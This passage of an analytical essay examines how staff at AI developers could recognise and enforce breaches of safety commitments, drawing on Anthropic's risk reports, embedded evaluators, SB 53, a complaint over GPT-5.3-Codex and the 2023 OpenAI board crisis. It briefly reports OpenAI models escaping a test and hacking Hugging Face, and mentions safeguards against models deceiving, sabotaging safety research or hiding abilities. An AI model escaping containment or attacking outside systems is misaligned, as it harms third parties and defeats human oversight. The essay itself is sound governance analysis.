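Agreement that the threshold had been crossed would have done little to settle whether Anthropic had broken its commitment. Under the 2025 policy, as Karnofsky read it, crossing a threshold of roughly this kind would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unless it had very strong safeguards or invoked the escape clause. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold calls for ambitious security research, closer monitoring of Anthropic's own AI development, checks on Claude's behaviour, and reports that outsiders review. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. Employees who wanted to accuse the company of a breach in November would have had to argue that it was doing these things too slowly or not well enough.

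On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a halt to the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had no clear obligation to do this, which counts against the view that it would never hold a model back without a binding promise. But the halt applied to general release, whereas the 2023 commitment had also covered training. Two days later version 3.4 was still the current policy, with no general commitment to pause, so ending the halt would not in itself violate that policy.

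## How a breach becomes known and who can declare it

Employees may agree on what a safety commitment means and all notice that the company has broken it, but still do nothing because none of them knows that the others have noticed.

### Why private knowledge is not enough

Suppose a company has promised to run a certain test before every release, and five engineers on different teams each notice that a new model has no test results. Each would object openly if at least three of the other four did too, but expects to lose a promotion if fewer join in. They haven't discussed it. If each engineer thinks there is a 30% chance any given colleague has noticed, the chance at least three of the four have noticed is only about 8%. So all five stay silent, and each may take the others' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

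Privately telling each engineer that all five have noticed the missing results would fail, like the private letters to the tenants of the freezing building, because nobody could tell whether the others had read their messages. Asking about the results at a staff meeting would work better, because each engineer would see the others hear the question.

The political scientist Michael Chwe built a theory of public ceremonies on this point in *Rational Ritual* (2001). In one example, two co-workers stand at opposite ends of a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to invite them for a drink. Each would get off only if the other did. If they can't catch each other's eye, both may stay on the bus, even though both heard the friend and want to go. Chwe argues that ceremonies and widely watched broadcasts help people coordinate because everyone in the audience knows that everyone else is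 watching. A newspaper story can help a company's staff coordinate in the same way, even if it reports only what most of them already suspected.

A news story or a question at a meeting can make it common knowledge that the results are missing. The engineers may still disagree about whether that breaks the promise.

### A public judge of what counts as a breach

Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) that ordinary people can enforce law by punishing violations themselves, provided that one recognised institution tells them which acts are wrongful. They cite medieval Iceland and gold-rush California as places that had law without a central body to enforce it.

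Their model has one seller and two buyers, who can make a contract with the seller in each period. The seller can gain by hurting a buyer. If one buyer boycotts for a period in response, the loss is too small to deter the seller, but a boycott by both is enough. The buyers see everything the seller does, but each has a private opinion about which acts break the contract, and they cannot discuss it. When an act might be a breach, neither knows whether the other will boycott.

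Hadfield and Weingast then add an institution that labels each act as a breach or not a breach. If it is common knowledge that both buyers follow the labels, each buyer knows when the other will boycott, and so does the seller.

The labels will sometimes differ from a buyer's own opinion. A buyer will take part only if the institution prevents enough of the acts that this buyer minds. In the notation of Weingast's repeated game, suppose the labels prevent a share *m* of the harm, *L*, that a group would otherwise suffer each period. Joining a boycott at cost *c* is then worthwhile if

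*c* ≤ *mδL*/(1 − *δ*).

With *L* at 3, *c* at 1 and *δ* at 0.5, *m* must be at least a third. The institution therefore has to serve everyone whose help is needed to carry out the punishment, but it can neglect everyone else. At an AI company, a judge who ruled only on matters that concern the safety team would soon lose the product engineers' support, but a judge who satisfied both groups could still ignore the public.

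Hadfield and Weingast derive a list of further properties by asking what a buyer would need to believe before joining a boycott.

| Property | What a person deciding whether to join needs |
|---|---|
| Publicity | Everyone can see the rulings and the material behind them |
| Clarity, consistency and uniqueness | Each case has one answer, and a recognised authority settles any doubt |
| Stability | The rules will last long enough to repay the cost of joining |
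| Prospectivity and congruence | The rules come before the acts, and rulings follow from the rules |
| Generality | People can work out how the rules apply to a new case |
| Impersonal, neutral and independent reasoning | The answer does not depend on who the judge is or who has influence over the judge |
| Public reasoning and an open process | People can present evidence and arguments, and everyone can follow the reasoning |

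These standards are strict because each buyer must be able to predict a ruling and be confident that the other buyer and the seller predict the same one. Hadfield and Weingast note that a government able to enforce any rule by itself would not need them. The standards matter when enforcement depends on volunteers, as it does for most safety commitments.

Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain how such an institution gets started. They also warn that one may be impossible where people's views are too far apart or the cases are too complex to classify consistently. AI safety may have both problems. Safety commitments have no recognised judge today, but a board committee, auditor, regulator or campaign group could try to become one.

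### Reporting a breach inside the company

An employee who suspects a breach can usually report it to a manager, a compliance officer or an anonymous channel like Anthropic's. The people who receive the report can correct an honest mistake quickly. But if the leadership approved the breach, the report goes to people who answer to the leadership, and the employee's colleagues don't learn about it. Each of the five engineers in the example could file a report and still believe they were the only one. A channel could avoid this by telling each person who reported an event how many others had reported it.

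A board committee has better access than any outsider and may be able to stop a release. At OpenAI, committee members also have a legal reason to put safety first. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure, they secured 20 concessions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group thinks the most important one is a duty on directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. But boards deliberate in private, so an employee waiting for a signal that colleagues will also see is unlikely to get one from them. A board that approved a breach would also be judging its own conduct.

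### OpenAI's exit agreements

People who leave a company can often speak more freely than those who stay. But until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that the agreement also barred them from admitting it existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, which might be worth millions of dollars.

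The secrecy also made it harder for common knowledge to form. When a safety researcher left without comment, former colleagues couldn't tell whether the researcher had no complaints or had signed away the right to voice them. Several people could have left over the same concern without any of them, or anyone still at the company, learning that it was shared.

The agreement became public partly because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign it. Kokotajlo said publicly that refusing meant giving up shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After Piper's first article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and denied knowing about the provision. Piper then published company documents that contained such provisions and had Altman's signature.

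Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the ban on criticism. According to The Decoder, Altman later confirmed that the company had removed the clauses that required silence and those that let it revoke stock options. That August, former employees openly criticised the company's direction in the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) to California's governor and legislative leaders.

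Publicity worked quickly in this dispute, but the agreements threatened employees' property, so almost everyone at OpenAI had a personal reason to object. Anyone could read the wording, and the company gave up little by withdrawing it. A skipped safety test would usually have none of these features. The case does more to show that a company can keep its staff from learning what their colleagues think than to show that publicity will enforce a safety commitment.

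### What developers publish about risk

Developers also publish reports on how dangerous their models are and what protections are in place. Employees and outsiders can then refer to the same document, but the company decides what to leave out.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace of progress, which was roughly the threshold in its safety framework. Anthropic also gave the evaluation organisation METR a private version of the report, which was less reassuring. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate in the private version just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

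METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and thought the public report would have been more informative if it had described the pace as about double. The public wording was not false, because it was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. But it would have led someone who read only the public version to think Anthropic was below the threshold, when reading both versions would have shown that the pace was too close to the threshold to tell.

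Anthropic has a reasonable defence for keeping some evidence private. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to let outside evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

### Evaluators with access inside the company

Evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this misses dangers that arise earlier in development. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says tests of a final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier.

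That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to do so. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his proposal, under which the evaluators would, among other things, check whether companies keep their safety commitments. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks.

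The comparison makes the evaluators look more secure than they are, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, that METR has too few staff, and that the two organisations are too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

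These are weaknesses in a judge who is supposed to be neutral, but METR did publish unwelcome findings. It said in November that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the research threshold by mid-July, although Anthropic's public report in August had put the company below it. By then Anthropic had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and had agreed that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the consulting company Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

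OpenAI's version is narrower than its chief executive promised. On 12 September, Altman pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to examine the company's own tests of model behaviour.

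Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. So an engineer couldn't tell an evaluator about a breach without the company knowing. In Cason and Mui's experiments, bystanders were more than twice as likely to resist when the ruler couldn't identify them.

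Apollo's rules on publication are better in some respects (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

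People disagree about whether OpenAI has broken its September promise. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired in October, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly retract. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't yet approved. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge but may satisfy the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators.

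Altman did not define "employee-like" and, it seems, did not set a deadline. OpenAI can therefore easily present the November agreements as a first step, and it is hard for anyone to say when the promise is broken. None of the four organisations has the job of deciding whether it has been broken. As the companies describe them, the projects examine OpenAI's models, tests and monitoring, but not whether OpenAI has followed its safety framework.

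### What the law protects and requires

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects some employees who report that a developer has broken the law, including by failing to follow its own framework, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them monthly on the company's response.

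The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A product engineer who happens to notice a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Even covered employees get this protection only for reports to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. It doesn't cover telling a journalist or posting in a company-wide channel. So the law helps the state find out about a breach but does little to make the breach common knowledge among the staff.

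New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It has no whistleblower section, so employees rely on the state's general labour law for protection.

The European Union goes further on public disclosure. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and lets the European Commission fine them. The Act also extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report violations of it, including contractors and former employees. The directive can protect someone who goes to the press, but generally only if earlier reports brought no adequate response or the danger is imminent. It's doubtful how much the directive would help an engineer in San Francisco.

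These laws also add to the documents that employees have to interpret. Alongside its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework that covers its obligations under SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. If the two documents seemed to conflict, staff might disagree about which one defined a breach.

A regulator could provide the authoritative ruling that Hadfield and Weingast's theory requires, but only on matters the law covers. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the attack.

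OpenAI also backed two California bills to formalize outside assessment. One would create a process for designating qualified independent assessors, and the other would require AI auditors to register and follow independence rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announced the company's support and conceded that AI laboratories still "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be quicker and more independent than building a private assessment industry from scratch.

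### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 a campaign group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California law. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk.

OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards when a model reached that level, meant to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

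OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests and that its own experts agreed, but admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's accompanying safety report.

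Nathan Calvin of Encode, another AI policy group, had read the documents and thought the wording was not ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This is a strong objection under Hadfield and Weingast's theory, in which people need to know the rule before the act. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it in its own favour and published that interpretation with the model. California law would have let OpenAI amend the framework openly, but by calling its interpretation a clarification, OpenAI could narrow the rule without admitting the change.

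The Midas Project met some of the requirements for a public judge, since it made its accusation openly and gave reasons others could check. But it could see only what OpenAI had published, and OpenAI's staff had no particular reason to expect their colleagues to accept its verdict. A campaign group that wanted to become a focal point would probably need a record of accurate judgments, including cases where it examined a complaint and cleared the company.

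The Attorney General could settle the question authoritatively, but the office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Such secrecy is normal and can protect an inquiry, but it leaves employees unable to tell whether officials are taking the complaint seriously. Ten months later, there is no known public ruling on whether OpenAI broke its framework.

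## The November 2023 OpenAI employee letter

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. The board agreed to take him back four days after the dismissal. This is the clearest case so far of employees at an AI developer overruling the people with formal authority over the company. But those people were the directors whose job was to hold management to OpenAI's mission, so the letter is an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes employees will enforce safety commitments.

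### From the dismissal to the return

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled both, and its independent directors held no shares.

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman. The board said in a statement that day (OpenAI, 2023) that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had made it hard for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. The four directors behind the decision were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman of the board. Brockman quit, and so did three senior researchers. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became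 interim chief executive.

Talks about Altman's return continued through the weekend but failed. On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group, with jobs for any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them. The Information (2023) reported the hiring at 12:17 a.m. Pacific time on Monday and the staff letter at 6:49 a.m.

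The letter's signers accused the directors of undermining "our mission and company" by the way they had dismissed Altman, lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI, and never giving evidence for their allegations. According to the letter's text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. They said they would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, two new lead independent directors joined the board, and Altman and Brockman got their jobs back.

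Sutskever signed the letter, although he had helped lead Altman's dismissal. He also wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*).

The board held out through Monday and gave way late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The staff did not get everything they had asked for. D'Angelo stayed on as a director, and the technology executive Bret Taylor was the only one of the letter's two suggested new directors to join. Taylor became chairman, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers took the third seat (Taylor, 2023). The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened.

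News reports disagree about how many people signed, mostly because the number kept rising all Monday.

| Time on 20 November | Signatures | Share of 770 employees |
|---|---|---|
| First reports | about 500 | 65% |
| Late morning | more than 650 | 84% |
| Early afternoon | more than 700 | 91% |
| Early evening | 737 | 96% |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% |

The first figure comes from Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The next three come from Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, which was updated through the day. The last is the Financial Times count, published in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Some reporters used a published copy of the letter that had 599 names when about 700 people had signed (Silicon Republic, 2023). Others put the workforce at 700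 instead of 770, which makes the same number of signatures look like a larger share.

### A person as the agreed line

The staff could have used OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, as a written standard. Employees and investors had signed agreements accepting that the charter "always comes first" (Fortune, 2023). But both sides said they were defending the mission.

OpenAI's mission did little to settle the dispute, because executives and the board disagreed about what it required. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later started a rival, sued the company for abandoning its charitable purpose. In an October 2025 deposition for that lawsuit, Sutskever recalled a meeting where executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled Toner answering that destroying the company would be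 consistent with it. The employees quoted her remark against the board in their letter.

Toner's answer is a defensible interpretation of the mission. A nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity rather than to perpetuate itself might in some circumstances do more good by letting its company fail. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be right, though he did not think November 2023 was one of them. Employees cannot tell which side has broken a promise this broad, just as a tenant cannot tell whether a landlord has broken a lease that guarantees "a comfortable home" instead of heating to 18 degrees.

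Everyone could tell whether the demand to bring back Altman had been met, without having to interpret a document. The staff's focal point was therefore a person, even though their letter referred to the mission.

Altman's dismissal is close to one of the two tests that follow from Hardin's account, in which someone removes a company's leaders but leaves its commitments in place. If employees coordinate around the leaders, they should resist, and at OpenAI they did. But the dismissal also put their shares at risk, so their resistance could reflect loyalty to Altman, concern about money, or both.

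### What the signatures made common knowledge

OpenAI's board announced Altman's firing on the company's website, so employees did not have to uncover the decision that angered them. On Saturday night, scores of employees posted heart emojis on X in support of Altman, according to *Artificial* (2024), a podcast about the company. Each could then see which colleagues were also upset and willing to show it under their own names.

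The letter showed employees how many of their colleagues were threatening to leave. Suppose an employee thought OpenAI could not survive losing 400 people. That employee might have guessed that most colleagues were angry, but not known whether 400 of them would threaten to leave. A news story reporting 500 signatures settled that question, and the employee knew that colleagues were reading the same story. People who signed after that were joining a letter that already looked likely to succeed.

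The published count can't have influenced the first 500 signers, though, because they signed before it appeared. Early signers are usually the most exposed, because the leadership can single them out. But much of OpenAI's leadership signed the letter. Murati signed first, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 about a book by the journalist Karen Hao. An engineer who signed early was defying four directors, most of whom did not work at the company, and agreeing with the managers who set pay and promotions.

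The board's case against Altman never became common knowledge. Sutskever had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, using many screenshots that Murati had given him. He sent it as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. The directors warned almost nobody else. In an interview transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner said they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out.

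That may have been a sound judgement about Altman, and secrecy helped the board dismiss him. But it also left the staff with no evidence to discuss once the news was out, so the board had almost no informed supporters. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Sutskever said in his deposition that he hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

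The number of signatures can also mislead, because employees may have signed for different reasons. Toner said some employees had experienced retaliation from Altman and were afraid to object when colleagues began calling for his return. Murati signed the letter, but in testimony played to the jury in 2026, she said Altman had created "chaos" and had at times deceived her and others, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. Support of 97% is consistent with nearly everyone trusting Altman, but also with half trusting him and most of the rest not wanting to be among the few missing names.

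### Why signing made sense

The signing rule based on Tullock's argument weighs what a signer can expect to gain, *πV* + *qs*, against the expected loss if the threat fails, (1 − *q*)*c*. It assumes that people can refuse to sign at no cost. At OpenAI they probably couldn't, so let *k* be the cost of refusing, such as the disapproval of colleagues. The employee then signs if

*πV* + *qs* + *k* ≥ (1 − *q*)*c*.

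Microsoft's offer lowered *c*, the loss to a signer if the threat failed. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises Business Insider's reporting that Microsoft had agreed to match OpenAI employees' pay, though only verbally. Salesforce publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned.

A planned share sale raised *V*, the value of success. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Within hours of Altman's dismissal, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested it would go ahead only if he returned. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, called the sale "as good as dead" without him. A typical employee had a share package worth $2 million over four years, according to Sohail.

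To illustrate how much each change could matter, suppose Altman's return is worth $1 million to an employee who has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being decisive. If Altman returns, the employee expects goodwill from him worth $20,000 for having signed. The employee would also pay $10,000 to avoid colleagues' disapproval. A failed threat would cost the employee $500,000 without a job offer and $100,000 with one.

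| Situation | Chance of success at which the employee signs |
|---|---|
| No job offer | 94% |
| Job offer from Microsoft | 74% |
| Job offer, and the shares are worth twice as much | 73% |
| Job offer, and refusing to sign costs $40,000 instead of $10,000 | 49% |

The job offer and the peer pressure make a large difference to whether an employee signs, but doubling the value of the shares makes almost none, because an ordinary employee would get the money anyway if enough others signed.

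The sale could still have mattered in other ways. A senior manager whose signature brings in fifty others has a much better chance of being decisive. If that chance is 5%, a $10 million stake adds $500,000 to the expected benefit of signing. Employees with a lot of money at stake also have a strong reason to press their colleagues to sign, so a high *V* across the company can lead to a high *k* for each employee.

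There is good evidence that employees were under pressure to sign the letter. Employees told Business Insider that they felt pushed to sign, and some people who hesitated got imploring calls and messages from colleagues. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who didn't sign, also said there was pressure. He agreed that the board should resign but objected to details of the letter.

The true *c* was probably lower than the table assumes. Refusing to sign would not have protected an employee's shares, because they would have lost much of their value if most of the staff left. Once an employee expects 700 colleagues to go, the safest choice may be to go too, which makes the letter a coordination game with very little room for free riding. The letter also wasn't binding, so an employee could sign it and later decide to stay.

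### Why the threat worked on the board

Several employees later told Business Insider that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff. One said nobody wanted to work there, and another doubted that Microsoft would compensate employees for lost shares. According to The Irish Times, the directors were ready on Monday to test whether the staff would quit. But even if two-thirds of the signers were bluffing, about 250 people would have left, including much of the senior leadership.

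Directors without shares had no money to lose, which should have made them hard to punish. But they cared about the mission, and a walkout to Microsoft would have hurt it, because most of the people who built OpenAI's models would have continued the same work at a company the nonprofit did not control. Microsoft's offer therefore made signing safer for employees and made refusing their demands more harmful to the mission. If the staff had threatened to scatter among a dozen companies, a cautious director might have accepted slower development to keep control.

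Investors also applied pressure. Venture capital firms explored legal action to force the board to reverse its decision, and Vinod Khosla, an early investor, publicly called on Shear to quit. Shontell wrote that she understood one of the firms had helped draft the staff letter. Meanwhile, some customers contacted the rivals Anthropic and Cohere about alternatives.

Microsoft's position was unusually strong because it stood to benefit wherever Altman ended up. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* cited people familiar with Microsoft's thinking, who said Altman could return to OpenAI only if the board resigned and the company's governance changed. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that he and colleagues had discussed fourteen possible directors for the new board. They vetoed at least two, though Nadella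 called their input suggestions, and one of the fourteen later joined the board, as WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reported.

With labour, capital and a ready employer all on one side, it's impossible to say how much the staff could have achieved alone.

### What the letter enforced

The letter mainly describes a breach of fair process. It objects to how the board dismissed Altman, says the directors gave no evidence, and notes that they replaced Murati within two days of appointing her. People with less reason to take Altman's side had similar complaints. Shear, the board's choice, said the process had "seriously damaged our trust", according to PYMNTS. He also threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Sutskever, who still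 defended the reasons for the dismissal in 2026, said the board had rushed it and lacked experience.

Staff who care about process have a real interest in punishing directors who remove a chief executive without explanation, because those directors might treat anyone that way. But the letter's demands don't fit the complaint very well. The natural remedy for a decision made without evidence is to publish the evidence or hold an independent inquiry. The employees instead told the board to reverse the decision and resign, and they didn't name any written rule that the directors had broken.

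Another interpretation is that the staff were protecting their leader and their money. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. A reporter on *Artificial* thought people also found Altman inspiring and enjoyed building what they saw as one of the most important products in the history of technology. Toner said staff heard very early on that either Altman would return with a board of his choosing or the company would be destroyed. They had many reasons to avoid the company's destruction, including the share sale, their jobs, and affection for their teams.

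Self-interest does not explain everyone's behavior. Sutskever said in his deposition that he wasn't worried about losing his shares that weekend, and at the trial he said he had put his life into OpenAI and didn't want it destroyed. His testimony may be biased, since he still held a stake worth about $7 billion and believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, but it is easy to believe, and many employees may have felt the same way. For someone who thinks OpenAI is the best hope for safe AI, saving the company and serving the mission are the same thing. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) quoted Sutskever as saying the mission was "larger than the structure".

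However, only the governance structure allowed anyone to check whether management was serving the mission. On the harshest reading, the staff disabled that check. The board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive and lost most of its members within a week. Any later board that considers dismissing a popular chief executive has to allow for the same reaction. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. OpenAI disbanded two of its main safety teams in 2024. The old board might have asked harder questions about this, but nobody has shown that it would have saved the teams.

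This describes the letter's effect better than its purpose. The letter asked for new independent directors, so few signers can have meant to free management from oversight. The board's oversight also survived in part. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Toner herself says the outcome was neither the destruction of the company nor the return of Altman without accountability that staff had heard about.

Myerson's theory of the autocrat's court helps explain why the check failed. In his theory, the court can depose a leader because its members are the captains whose support the leader needs to win battles. OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Altman, but apart from Sutskever its members were outsiders. Altman depended on engineers and investors, and the board needed their support for his removal to last. Directors in that position need to win over some of the company before they act, or at least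 have a case ready to publish the moment they do.

The three readings are compatible, and different signers probably had different motives. The process complaint explains why reasonable people could sign with a clear conscience. It explains less well why 97% of the staff signed within a day, which had more to do with the job offer, the money and pressure from colleagues.

### What would be missing after a safety breach

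This one letter shows that employees of an AI developer can act together on a large scale, very quickly, and succeed, so free riding does not always stop them. It doesn't show which of the favourable conditions they needed, because all of them were present at once.

As far as anyone has established, the board also did not dismiss Altman over a broken safety commitment. In a post quoted by Fortune (2023), Shear said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Taylor has said that the WilmerHale review found the decision was not based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI never released the full report to employees or the public. In May 2026, the jury in Musk's case sided with OpenAI after its lawyers argued that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict therefore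 does little to settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

One of the allegations behind the dismissal did concern a safety procedure. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release, and that she did not believe him (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever's memo described what appears to be the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo. Toner separately accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

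If the allegation is true, it shows how hard it is for employees to punish such a breach. Only a few people knew about it, and even they were unsure of the facts. Sutskever heard about it from Murati, and said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Those with concerns raised them privately with the directors. The rest of the staff then forced those directors out, apparently without knowing that a safety procedure was part of the complaint.

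Even if the whole company had known about the skipped review, employees would still have had to agree that skipping it broke a promise, and Altman could have said that the lawyers had approved it. A demand to run the review would have been clear enough, but the executives would have been the letter's target, so they would not have been its first signers. Investors who wanted an early launch would have had no reason to help draft it.

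The payoffs would also change. Suppose a successful safety letter is worth $50,000 to an employee who has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of being decisive and no job offer. Refusing to sign still costs $10,000 in disapproval, an assumption that favours signing, since colleagues with shares might disapprove of signing instead. But if the letter succeeds, the signer goes on working for the executives he or she defied, so *s*, the private gain from signing, becomes a loss of, say, $20,000. That employee won't sign even if success is certain. The employee has reason to fear such a loss. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests first, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

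A sense of duty could change the result. If the employee would give up $50,000 to do the right thing whether or not the letter worked, they would sign if it had at least a 92% chance of success. If they also had a job offer that cut the cost of failure from $500,000 to $100,000, they would sign at about a 50% chance.

Of the conditions for enforcement, a punishment that hurts is the most likely to be met. A developer still can't build models without its engineers, and its managers usually have far more money at stake than the directors did in 2023. Brockman testified that his shares were worth around $30 billion. Getting enough employees to threaten to resign is difficult, and a job offer like Microsoft's would be hard to find. Microsoft's main goal in November 2023 was to keep its access to the most advanced AI, and a company with that goal has little reason to recruit people who are resigning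 to delay a launch.

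## Employee action over safety since 2023

Executives supported the OpenAI letter of November 2023, every signer had a job offer, and a large share sale was at stake. Employees at AI developers have protested several times without those advantages, and comparing the results gives some idea of how much they mattered. The first big protest was at Google, before 2023.

### Google's weapons pledge

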